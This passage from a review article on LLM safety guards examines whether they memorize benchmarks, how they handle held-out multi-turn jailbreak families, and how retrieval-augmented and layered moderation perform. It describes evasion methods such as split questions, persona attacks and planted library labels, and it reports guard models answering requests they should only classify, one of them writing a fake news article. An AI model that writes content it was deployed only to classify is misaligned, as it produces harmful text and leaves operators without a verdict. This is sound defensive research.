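| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
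| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the sets' different mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. The smaller Granite model shows no clear drop either. Young suggests it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where operators expect new attacks, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts and flagged about a third of the harmless ones. The top three models in the table did get much worse at catching harmful prompts.

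Memorization is only one possible reason. Most of the new prompts have a professional framing, which makes them harder whether or not a guard has seen them. Across all ten guards, 87% of the business-framed prompts and 74% of the research-framed ones got through, as did 46% of the jailbreaks in a public collection from 2022 and 2023. Only 8–24% of the plainly worded requests in JailbreakBench got through, depending on the category. JailbreakBench and the jailbreak collection are both public, so the difference between their results must have a cause other than memorization.

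Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found an even larger difference between kinds of public prompt. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but 28.9% of jailbreaks. Its recall on jailbreaks is close to its recall on both of Young's sets, and most of Young's public harmful prompts were also jailbreaks.

Some of Young's new prompts also look harmless. Examples from the harmful categories include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, a request for a late refund after a bereavement, and a request to describe how an organization would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but many real policies would allow these requests. A guard that lets them through may be correctly applying a different policy.

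Two other findings are relevant to Young's explanation. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point across seven versions of the instructions, which Young takes as a sign that it learned general ideas of safety. This is hard to reconcile with severe overfitting, although stability under different instructions doesn't show that a guard can handle different requests. Young also suggests that larger guards may memorize more, since the smaller ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 models were more accurate overall than the larger ones. But recall fell more for the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, from about 48% to between 22% and 30%, than for the 9-billion-parameter version.

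Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination and that a change in the kind of prompt could explain the gap. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

### Guard models that answered the request

Two guards sometimes answered prompts instead of classifying them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. When a prompt asked for a sample fake news article for a journalism class, the Granite model wrote one. The rates are approximate because Young found these cases with an automated search for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand.

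Young attributes this behaviour to certain prompts that make the models fall back on their original training as general assistants. If so, fine-tuning taught them to classify some kinds of prompt but did not fully replace the older behaviour, which is another failure to generalize. Young warns that such a guard could itself produce harmful content. Users would see it only if the operator's software passed on the guard's text, so the more likely problem is that the guard gives no verdict.

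### A perfect score and a zero

Neves and colleagues report an even sharper contrast for protectai-v2, a 184-million-parameter detector. Its F1 was 1.000 on one test set and 0.000 on another, which they present as evidence of memorization and a complete failure to generalize. The first set contained 50 LLM-written prompts. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that it partly overlaps with public data, since the LLM may have reproduced known attacks. The second was JBB-Behaviors, the 200 JailbreakBench requests that Young also used, half of them harmful and half harmless.

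The two sets probably test different tasks. Protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. The first set included prompt injections and jailbreaks, while the harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors mostly ask for something forbidden in plain words. Fomin tested the same detector on larger datasets, where it caught none of the plain harmful requests but 73.6% of the jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a secret password. A detector that had only memorized 50 prompts would not have done that. Protectai-v2 seems to have learned to recognize attempts at manipulation, so it misses a plain request for help with fraud because the request doesn't try to manipulate the model.

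The zero itself is also questionable. Neves and colleagues say they used the best threshold for each model. But half of the 200 requests are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.667. No model could score lower than that at its best threshold.

Protectai-v2's AUROC on the same set was 0.600. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector's scores therefore contained a little information about harm, and its F1 was zero mainly because almost no request reached its threshold. GuardNet's F1 of 0.714 is only slightly above what flagging every request would score.

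### Holding out whole families of attack

Researchers can test generalization more directly by removing an entire kind of attack from the training data. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) did this in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* for conversations that are harmful as a whole although each message looks acceptable. They first found a shortcut in an existing dataset, CoSafe. All 750 conversations with gradual escalation had three user turns and all 1,050 others had one, so a program that only counted turns could separate the two groups perfectly.

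Their own benchmark, CRA-Bench, gives every conversation eight user turns and matches harmful and harmless conversations by topic. It has five families of attack, in which the user splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, wears down the chatbot's refusals, gradually collects personal details about someone, leads the chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona, or hides a harmful request among long harmless ones.

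The detector, CRA-Net, is a small neural network that tracks three signals through a conversation: drift from the opening topic, the build-up of sensitive information, and a decline in refusals. The table gives its AUROC for each family with and without that family in the training data. The last column comes from a version of the benchmark with only three families.

| Family | Included in training | Held out, four others in training | Held out, two others in training |
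|---|---|---|---|
| Split question | 0.905 | 0.339 | 0.161 |
| Worn-down refusals | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.914 |
| Personal details | 0.971 | 0.418 | 0.076 |
| Persona | 0.864 | 0.745 | – |
| Hidden among harmless requests | 0.974 | 0.636 | – |

CRA-Net did well on every family it had trained on, but it handled only one held-out family without difficulty. That family was worn-down refusals, which show up directly in one of CRA-Net's three signals regardless of wording. On two other held-out families it did worse than guessing, because it tended to score harmless conversations higher than harmful ones. For the family involving personal details, Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's design. The harmless conversations discussed famous historical figures, while the harmful ones discussed invented people, so the harmless ones contained more recognizable names and looked more sensitive.

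Training on more families raised the average from 0.38 to 0.59 on the three families that appear in both of the last two columns. That is still close to guessing, so four families were not enough for CRA-Net to learn a general concept of a harmful conversation.

Two small guard models that had not trained on CRA-Bench, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and the smallest Qwen3Guard, did much better, scoring at least 0.979 on every family. The harm must therefore have been easy to recognize from the text, and CRA-Net's failures came from what it had learned and the signals it could use. But the guards trained on much more data, which may have included similar attacks, so these families were not necessarily new to them.

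Mishra and colleagues also tested for memorized wording. They had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each of the 75 templates behind the three-family benchmark and repeated the experiment. CRA-Net's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, a drop they attribute to memorized templates. A variant trained to ignore differences between families stayed at 0.919.

The drop is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, because each detector was retrained on the paraphrased conversations before being tested on others of the same kind. The drop may partly show that more varied conversations are harder to classify. Another variant improved, from 0.881 to 0.931. Training on the original templates and testing on the paraphrases would have measured memorization more directly.

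Finally, the study tested the detectors on 750 escalating conversations written by people and 222 harmless ones of the same length. CRA-Net's AUROC was 0.919, but at the threshold chosen on synthetic data it caught only 20.7% of the harmful conversations. Its ranking carried over to human writing much better than its threshold did. Llama Guard 3's AUROC fell to 0.695. The study's two figures for Qwen3Guard contradict each other. It reports an AUROC of 0.997, but also that catching 90% of the harmful conversations would require flagging every harmless one.

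### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin tested how much classifiers rely on recognizing which dataset a prompt came from, a reliance that may also have inflated Ahmed and colleagues' results. The test used 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. The classifier was logistic regression on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

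In the usual test, cross-validation, the classifier trains on four fifths of the prompts and is tested on the rest, so it has seen other prompts from every dataset. Fomin compared this with training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

| Language model | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
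| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (4B) | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (2B) | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Neves and colleagues cite this work for an inflation of "up to 8.4 points", but that figure is for Llama alone, and the full range goes nearly twice as high. Individual datasets varied even more. With Llama, accuracy fell by 25 points on one dataset and by 1 point on another. On a set of attacks on AI agents, the classifier caught 98.9% when it used Llama's activations and none when it used those of the smallest Qwen model. An operator therefore can't predict from good results in the usual test how well a classifier will do on any particular new source.

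Part of the problem is how researchers assemble these datasets. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can get the label right by recognizing the source. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's source, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time. The gap also appears in five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out.

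Fomin also looked for features that depend on particular datasets. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features that people can interpret more easily, and the classifier gives each feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset *i* in turn and calculated the feature's retention:

*r*ⱼ = the lowest value, over all datasets *i*, of (*w*ⱼ without dataset *i*) / (*w*ⱼ with all datasets).

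A retention near 1 means the feature stays about equally important whichever dataset is missing. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was absent. If features with a retention below one half are counted as shortcuts, they make up 28% of the 50 most important features in Llama and 44% in Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off.

It's less clear that these features cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. Removing all 14 of Llama's shortcut features lowered AUROC by only 0.1 point, because other features made up for them. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their sources changed the results by −1.75 to +0.7 points. *False Sense of Security*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, reaches a compatible conclusion from controlled experiments, in which similar classifiers learned superficial patterns instead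 of harmfulness.

The held-out result may also overstate the gap. Fomin pooled scores from 17 classifiers with different training data, and the best threshold varied widely among them. Combining scores on different scales can lower the AUROC even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. But most of the drops in accuracy on individual datasets, which don't involve pooled rankings, were also large.

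These results mostly concern learning a source's style rather than memorizing individual prompts. No malicious prompt appeared in more than one dataset. When Fomin held out a dataset, the classifier lost that dataset's examples, style and sometimes kind of attack together, so the gap can't show how much each mattered.

A further test held out whole categories. For plain harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset missing to 44.6% with both missing. For jailbreaks, it hardly changed, from 70.8% to 69.8%. Having examples from one dataset of plain harmful requests therefore greatly improved accuracy on the other, but the two jailbreak datasets seem to have helped little with each other.

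Fomin also tried a method closer to matching, which compared a prompt's activations with the average activations for malicious prompts and for harmless ones. On held-out datasets, its accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. It did worst on instructions hidden in emails and other documents, but flagged fewer ordinary emails. Using closeness instead of trained weights did not generally protect against unfamiliar data.

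### A test that would isolate memorization

To measure memorization, a study would have to vary only whether the moderation system had seen a prompt before. It could start with a pool of unpublished harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic in a similar style. Researchers would randomly divide the pairs into sets *A* and *B*, so that both sets had the same kinds of harm, about the same difficulty and the same share of harmless prompts.

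They would then train two copies of a guard model, the first with set *A* and the second with set *B*, and otherwise identical data. With each copy's threshold set to the same false positive rate on separate harmless prompts, let *R*₁(*A*) be the first copy's recall on set *A*, and so on. The effect of prior exposure is

½ [(*R*₁(*A*) − *R*₂(*A*)) + (*R*₂(*B*) − *R*₁(*B*))].

If each copy caught 95% of the harmful prompts it had seen and 80% of those it had not, the effect would be 15 percentage points. A prompt's difficulty cancels out because one copy has seen it and the other has not. A matcher would need no training, since the operator could load *A* or *B* into its library.

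The same two copies could show how far the effect extends. The researchers would replace the test prompts with near copies, then reworded versions, then disguised ones. If the advantage disappeared as soon as the wording changed, the guard would have memorized the wording. If it survived rewording but not disguise, the guard would have learned something broader that still depended on the prompt stating its purpose. To test novel harm, the researchers would give each copy examples of a harm that the other lacked, such as toll scams for one and fake job offers for the other, in equal numbers. The formula would then measure how much it helps to have seen the harm at all.

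Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial guard, but they could compare its responses to a published prompt with its responses to many new versions of that prompt. The newsletter aithos did this with chat models in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*. It took a published insider-trading scenario, wrote 200 versions with the same meaning and a range of lengths, gave each version to every model 100 times, and counted how often the model made the forbidden trade.

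If a guard caught a published prompt far more reliably than nearly all of its rewordings, that would be a sign of memorization. One such prompt would be weak evidence, since its wording might just be unusually clear. The same gap across many published prompts would be stronger evidence, especially if guards trained before the prompts were published did not show it.

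## Giving the judge retrieved examples

A retrieval-augmented judge is an LLM judge whose prompt includes the library entries nearest to the new request. These entries give it earlier decisions that a judge with only a policy lacks, and unlike a matcher, it can consider whether they apply to the request. For the toll message, the entries might be a grandson scam labelled harmful and a question about paying a toll labelled harmless. The judge then has to decide which one is more like the new request in the ways that bear on harm.

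This line of work largely starts with Class-RAG, which Chen and colleagues at Meta published in 2024. Later systems build on it or use it as a baseline.

### How Class-RAG reaches a verdict

Chen and colleagues developed Class-RAG on prompts for image generators, not chat requests. Their training data came from CoPro, a dataset from *Latent Guard* (2024) that covers 723 harmful concepts. To build the library, they clustered each concept's training prompts and kept the most central prompt in each cluster, which produced 3,484 harmless and 3,566 harmful entries. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote a short explanation for each entry's label.

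When a prompt arrives, the system retrieves the two nearest harmful entries and the two nearest harmless ones, with their explanations. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reads all four alongside the prompt and answers "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" is the score. During training, the model also learned to cite an example and justify its verdict after giving it, so in use the system can stop after one word.

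The judge always gets two entries of each kind, so counting the labels can't help it and it has to compare the prompt with the entries. The system sets no minimum similarity, so a prompt gets four examples even if the library contains nothing relevant. There is no written policy, only an instruction to check for unsafe content according to the examples.

The examples therefore have to be good, but some are flawed. In one training prompt, a surgeon guiding a scalpel with a "steady hand" is labeled unsafe, while a surgeon doing much the same with a "confident hand" is labeled safe. Another entry, which describes an old man telling stories of his youth, is labeled "unsafe", and its explanation is apparently an error message from the software meant to write the explanation.

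### Small gains on noisy text

Class-RAG had a perfect AUPRC of 1.000 on clean CoPro prompts, but so did a Llama-3-8B that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned without retrieval. Both also scored 1.000 on CoPro's out-of-distribution test, which uses concepts reserved for evaluation. Some of the labels look arbitrary, so both models probably learned patterns in how the two kinds of prompt were produced, as Fomin's classifiers did with other datasets.

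The models differed only when Chen and colleagues added noise, such as typos, merged words or lookalike characters. Across the clean prompts and eight kinds of noise, Class-RAG averaged 0.938 and the model without retrieval 0.908. The largest gain was on lookalike characters, from 0.697 to 0.805. On the reserved concepts, the averages were closer, at 0.920 and 0.915, and the model without retrieval did better on merged and split words.

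The advantage also depended on the encoder. With a small encoder that Meta had trained on moderation data, Class-RAG averaged 0.912 on the main test, about the same as the model without retrieval, and 0.901 on the reserved concepts, where it scored lower than that model.

Retrieval may not explain the original gain, because the two models also differed in their training. The comparison model had a list of seven harm categories in its prompt instead of examples from the library, and it learned to give labels without justifying them.

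### A new source of prompts

Chen and colleagues then tried two outside datasets. I2P++ combines harmful prompts from the I2P dataset with photo captions from COCO, which they assumed were all harmless. Unsafe Diffusion is much smaller and more like CoPro. The table gives AUPRC on clean prompts and the average over clean and noisy ones.

| System | I2P++, clean | I2P++, average | Unsafe Diffusion, clean | Unsafe Diffusion, average |
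|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B trained without retrieval | 0.165 | 0.141 | 0.867 | 0.803 |
| Class-RAG, original library | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| Class-RAG, no examples | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Class-RAG, 1,691 entries added | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.985 | 0.974 |

*Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) gives the size of I2P as 4,703 prompts, so about 16% of I2P++ is harmful and a random score would have an AUPRC of about 0.16. With its original library, Class-RAG did only a little better than that. Adding 1,691 entries from the two outside datasets raised its score from 0.229 to 0.791 without any retraining. The average rose from 0.235 to 0.677. (One of the paper's tables prints the last figure as 0.912, but the nine results in the column average 0.677, which is also the figure in the text.)

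The first additions helped most. Adding 212 entries raised the I2P++ average to 0.501, which accounted for 60% of the total gain. The average reached 0.554 with 425 entries and 0.577 with 850. It also rose when the judge saw more entries at a time, from 0.632 with two to 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight, but each extra entry makes the prompt longer and the verdict more expensive.

Class-RAG did better with no examples than with examples from the original library, which didn't cover the new prompts. On the same test prompts, with the same noise and the same measure, the version without examples scored higher in all nine conditions on both datasets. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the model for this test or just left the examples out of its prompt. If they just left them out, irrelevant examples made the same judge worse, but if they retrained it, some of the difference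 may come from the training.

One of the published prompts shows how this could happen. The text to classify was a noisy caption about a clock tower. The system retrieved examples about the old man telling stories, another old man described in vulgar terms, a dancer at a festival and a giggling child. None of these helps classify the caption, and both examples about old men are labeled "unsafe".

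The table gives another reason to doubt that retrieval explains the noise results. Without examples, Class-RAG averaged 0.303 on I2P++, more than twice the score of the model trained without retrieval. Neither model was given examples, so the difference must come from how Chen and colleagues trained and prompted them.

### Reversing the labels

To test how closely the judge follows its examples, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the original library, removed the explanations and repeated the test on CoPro. The judge's verdict changed from harmless to harmful for 99.49% of harmless prompts, but from harmful to harmless for only 12.29% of harmful ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which they think left the model with its own memory of unsafe content.

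Another possible explanation is that the judge flags most prompts when the explanations are missing or the examples make no sense. It had learned from examples with explanations, and it flagged 93% of all prompts with the reversed library. A test with correct labels and no explanations would have separated the two effects.

The labels must still have had some influence, because the judge flagged 99.5% of the harmless prompts and 87.7% of the harmful ones. A judge that ignored the labels should have flagged harmful prompts at least as often as harmless ones.

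This asymmetry helps an operator who wants to block something quickly, but it may make false positives harder to correct. Storing harmless programming questions can stop a matcher from flagging the question about killing a Python process, but a judge like Class-RAG's might flag it anyway. The test doesn't show whether it would, because it used "safe" labels to overrule correct verdicts, and mistaken verdicts may be easier to overturn. Chen and colleagues list the judge's weak response to safe examples as a problem for future work.

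Because of this asymmetry, a wrong "unsafe" label in the library would probably cause more wrong verdicts than a wrong "safe" one, whether the label is a mistake or an attacker planted it.

### Adapting to a dataset or recognizing a new harm

The improvement on I2P++ shows that Class-RAG can adapt to a new source of prompts without retraining, but not that it generalizes to new harms. The added entries came from the validation parts of the same two datasets as the test prompts. Chen and colleagues selected them from 9,264 labelled prompts, whereas an operator who has just discovered toll scams would have only a handful of examples.

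I2P++ makes the task even easier because all its harmless items are photo captions, while the harmful ones are prompts from a website for AI-generated images. A caption's nearest neighbours in the enlarged library will therefore often be other captions, all labelled harmless. The judge could improve a great deal just by learning which style of text goes with which label. Comparisons with a plain matcher using the same entries and with a judge retrained on the 9,264 prompts would have helped here, but the study includes neither.

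A better test would use matched harmful and harmless prompts, as a test for memorization should. It would add to the library only a few examples of a harm that had been missing from both the library and the training data. If the judge then caught requests involving that harm that didn't closely resemble the examples, without flagging more harmless requests, that would be evidence of generalization.

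*CARO* (2026) criticizes Class-RAG on similar grounds, arguing that it can only use analogies from its database and can't form new ones for an unfamiliar case. This is slightly overstated, since a judge could apply the reasoning behind a grandson scam to a toll scam. But the result with the original library suggests that distant examples can also make its judgments worse.

Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026), in *RAG-Safe*, give another reason to ask how much retrieval contributes. They kept each original and its paraphrases together in either the training or the test data, so that no test item had a reworded copy in the training data. With this split, conventional retrieval-augmented systems caught only 44% of harmful content, whether they used commercial or open-source models. The RAG-Safe system added rewritten training examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless, more varied retrieval,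 and a decision rule that favours recall. It caught about 56%, and its overall accuracy was about 66%.

A classifier without retrieval behaved similarly. Salinas-Medina and Liu conclude that the gains don't depend on one architecture, but the result also suggests that the gains may not depend on retrieval. The added examples and the more lenient rule for flagging could account for much of the improvement.

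### When retrieved text misleads

Examples are most useful when they supply a fact that the judge lacks. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes a music app whose user asks for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed". The request looks alarming without the information that this is a song title. But retrieval can also return a misleading example. For a harmless remark about disliking the colour black, it may return a racist remark about Black people, because the two share most of their words.

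Guo and colleagues, at Apple, measured the effect with a small classifier (395 million parameters). They trained one version on requests alone and another on requests with retrieved examples. For a third version, they added misleading material, such as loosely related or contradictory examples, and text with typing errors. The table gives F1 scores. The average covers six datasets, weighted by size.

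| Training | Average | ToxicChat | Prosocial | Dynahate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.557 | 0.638 | 0.570 | 0.528 |
| Retrieved examples | 0.563 | 0.622 | 0.601 | 0.471 |
| Retrieved examples and misleading material | 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.641 | 0.516 |

Ordinary retrieval raised the average score by only 0.006 and lowered the score on Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, by 0.057. Guo and colleagues found that 71% of the contexts retrieved for Dynahate were misleading. Training on misleading material recovered most of the loss on Dynahate and raised the average score by 0.043 over the version without retrieval. Some of this gain may come from the typing errors and other altered text, which might have helped a classifier without retrieval too.

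A version of the final system with 149 million parameters takes about 3 milliseconds per request, and retrieval adds about 2 milliseconds, so consulting a library doesn't have to make moderation slow.

Even harmless text can change a judge's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. One passage alone caused most of the effect.

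The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts on harmless requests that sound dangerous, but here two thirds of the changes were corrections. The passages seem to have made the guards more inclined to answer "safe", which reduces errors on harmless requests but adds them on harmful ones. Telling the guards to ignore the passages made three of the five more stable, but it increased the share of changes that were errors for four of the five.

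Unlike in Class-RAG, the passages had no labels and were part of the text that the guards had to judge, and the guards had not been trained to use retrieved material. Still, the results show that a judge can react to the general character of the added text as well as to its relevance. Encyclopedia passages pushed verdicts towards "safe", while Class-RAG's reversed library pushed them towards "unsafe".

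In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied fixed examples in the instructions of the model that answers the user. They added three sample exchanges to two kinds of safety instruction and measured how often the model replied safely to jailbreaks. One kind gave the model the role of a safe and harmless assistant, and the other gave it the task of providing safe responses. On one benchmark, the effect of adding examples ranged from a 4.7-point increase in the share of safe replies to a 21.2-point decrease. The largest decrease came from examples unrelated to safety, such as a question about the capital of France.

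Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role instructions and weaken task instructions. The evidence that they strengthen role instructions is thin, because the positive averages leave out the one reasoning model in the comparison, which got worse. The negative averages for task instructions include it. With all five models included, the average change under role instructions was +0.1 points for general examples and −0.9 for examples of refusals. Across all four benchmarks, every combination of instruction and example had a negative average, although results varied widely between models. An operator therefore can't assume that adding examples of good behaviour is harmless.

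### A written policy or past decisions

If the operator already has a detailed policy, examples may add little. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave the models either the full policy or short definitions of each category along with past moderation decisions, which included ten posts from each category of harm and ten harmless posts.

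Performance depended heavily on how the examples were chosen. Most models did best with the most typical posts in each category, meaning those closest to the category's average embedding. With these examples, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 on randomly sampled posts, compared with 0.60 with the full policy. The typical examples also made some judges stricter. For instance, Gemma 4's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so small differences in these scores mean little.

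Choosing the posts most similar to the one under review, as a retrieval-augmented judge does, gave much worse results. The models flagged too many posts, especially as rude. This may be partly because the harmless examples came from the accounts of verified organizations such as news outlets and universities. An ordinary user's irritable but acceptable post would look more like the harmful examples than like a university's announcement. Class-RAG avoids this by retrieving the nearest harmless entries too.

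Some of the examples were probably also mislabelled. The labels came from Bluesky's moderation service, and when Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts it had labelled, they considered only 83.7% harmful.

Examples also slowed Gemma 4, largely because they included images. It processed about 10 posts a minute with typical examples and about 49 text-and-image posts a minute with the full policy. Retrieved text examples would slow a judge less, but they still lengthen every prompt. They also change from one request to the next, so the operator can't process them once and reuse the result, as it could with a fixed policy.

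### When the policy changes

The case for examples is stronger where the policy depends on fine distinctions that are hard to put into words. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Moderators sorted the posts into four risk levels. They then applied a revised policy with new exceptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table shows precision averaged across the four levels. Recall followed the same pattern.

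| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| General model with policy | 49.8% | 45.9% |
| General model with retrieved examples, labels never updated | 64.9% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| CaseLaw, labels updated | 84.6% | 82.9% |

Retrieved examples improved the general model by 15 points under the original policy. Class-RAG, which combines retrieval with fine-tuning, was only about 2 points better than fine-tuning alone. A fine-tuned model has learned from thousands of labelled posts, so four more may add little. Under the revised policy, the outdated examples still improved the general model by 8 points, presumably because four fifths of the labels had not changed.

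CaseLaw, Lu and colleagues' own system, classifies posts by their similarity to past cases rather than with an LLM judge. A trained language model called NoteCap first describes each post in a fixed format, keeping the suspicious phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar of 40,000 past cases and takes a vote among those whose similarity exceeds a threshold set separately for each case. If none does, the post goes to a person. Replacing NoteCap's descriptions with the original posts lowered precision by about 20 points, which is consistent with EDDF's gains from matching summaries.

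Class-RAG's drop from 79.5% to 66.0% is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues describe its library as editable but don't make clear whether they updated its labels, as they did for CaseLaw. If they didn't, the comparison is unfair to Class-RAG. If they did, the fine-tuned judge kept applying the old policy from its weights even when the retrieved examples contradicted that policy, which would be a serious problem for a method whose main claimed advantage is adapting without retraining.

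Updating the labels also takes considerable work. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of CaseLaw's 40,000 cases needed a new label, and someone had to identify those cases.

Lu and colleagues recommend a large library with similar numbers of cases for each label and few near duplicates, because duplicates can repeat one labelling error many times in a vote. If a judge always gets two examples of each kind, balance matters less, but duplicates may matter more because two copies of the same request would take up both of the harmful examples.

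### Advertising review at Google

Google has used LLMs to review advertisements for policy violations since at least 2024, when cost was the main obstacle. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company first filtered the ads, removed duplicates and grouped similar ads into clusters. An LLM then reviewed one ad from each cluster, without using similar ads to inform its decision, and the system applied its verdict to the rest.

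A later system reverses this order. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) retrieve past examples, add information about the reasoning behind their labels, and give both to an LLM to make the decision. They report that Google can start enforcing a rule against a new pattern of violation within days, and that the system memorizes and generalizes better than traditional models. Google's public summary gives no error rates to support the claim of better performance. The claim about speed is more plausible, because adding examples is quicker than collecting enough data to retrain a classifier, and many ads that break a rule in a new way are likely to resemble one another.

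## Running the matcher and the judge together

A retrieval-augmented judge uses the library to produce a single verdict. An operator can instead run the matcher and the judge separately and combine their verdicts. The matcher's decisions then stay traceable, and a bad library entry can't distort the judge's verdict. Whether the pair does better than the judge alone depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and on whether they miss the same requests.

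### Two verdicts, three arrangements

The system can flag a request if either method classifies it as harmful, or only if both do. A third option is a cascade, in which the matcher decides the clear cases and passes the rest to the judge.

Suppose the matcher misses 40% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, while the judge misses 20% and wrongly flags 3%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Under the "either" rule, the system misses a harmful request only if both methods miss it, so it misses 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% of them. It accepts a harmless request only if both methods accept it, so it wrongly flags 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.94%. Under the "both" rule, the system misses 1 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 52% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of harmless ones.

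| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 40% | 2% |
| Judge alone | 20% | 3% |
| Flag if either objects | 8% | 4.94% |
| Flag only if both object | 52% | 0.06% |

If 500 of a million requests (0.05%) are harmful, the judge alone would catch 400 of them and wrongly flag about 30,000 harmless requests. Adding the matcher under the "either" rule would catch 60 more harmful requests but wrongly flag about 19,400 more harmless ones. The "both" rule would reduce false positives to about 600 but catch only 240 harmful requests.

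The drop in misses from 20% to 8% also overstates what the matcher adds, because the operator could have lowered the judge's threshold instead. If the judge alone missed fewer than 8% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 4.94%, the operator would be better off without the matcher.

### When both miss the same requests

Independence is a strong assumption. If the matcher catches only requests that the judge also catches, the "either" rule still misses 20%, and the matcher adds only false positives. At the other extreme, if the judge catches everything that the matcher misses, the pair misses nothing.

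For novel harms, the matcher adds little even if its errors are independent of the judge's. If the matcher misses 95% of them and the judge misses 20%, the "either" rule misses 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%, one percentage point less than the judge alone. The "both" rule misses 96%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two safeguards miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same requests, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

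share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In the example, this is 0.08 + 0.196ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, the pair misses about 14% of requests instead of 8%. The correlation can't exceed 0.61 here because the matcher misses twice as many requests as the judge. At that value, the pair misses 20%, the same as the judge alone.

False positives can overlap too. If both methods flag a question about a Python process because it contains the word "kill", requiring them to agree won't prevent the false positive. In the example, the "both" rule's false positive rate could be as high as 2%, over thirty times what it would be if the two methods' errors were independent.

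The matcher and the judge will probably miss some of the same requests, partly because some harmful requests are hard for any system to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards one at a time on a small chat model, attacking each with prompts tailored to it. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation between successful attacks averaged 0.585. It fell to 0.171 after they adjusted for how easily each harmful request succeeded with no safeguard. These correlations can't be used directly in the formula because the attack prompts differed between safeguards. Also, none of the seven safeguards was a matcher.

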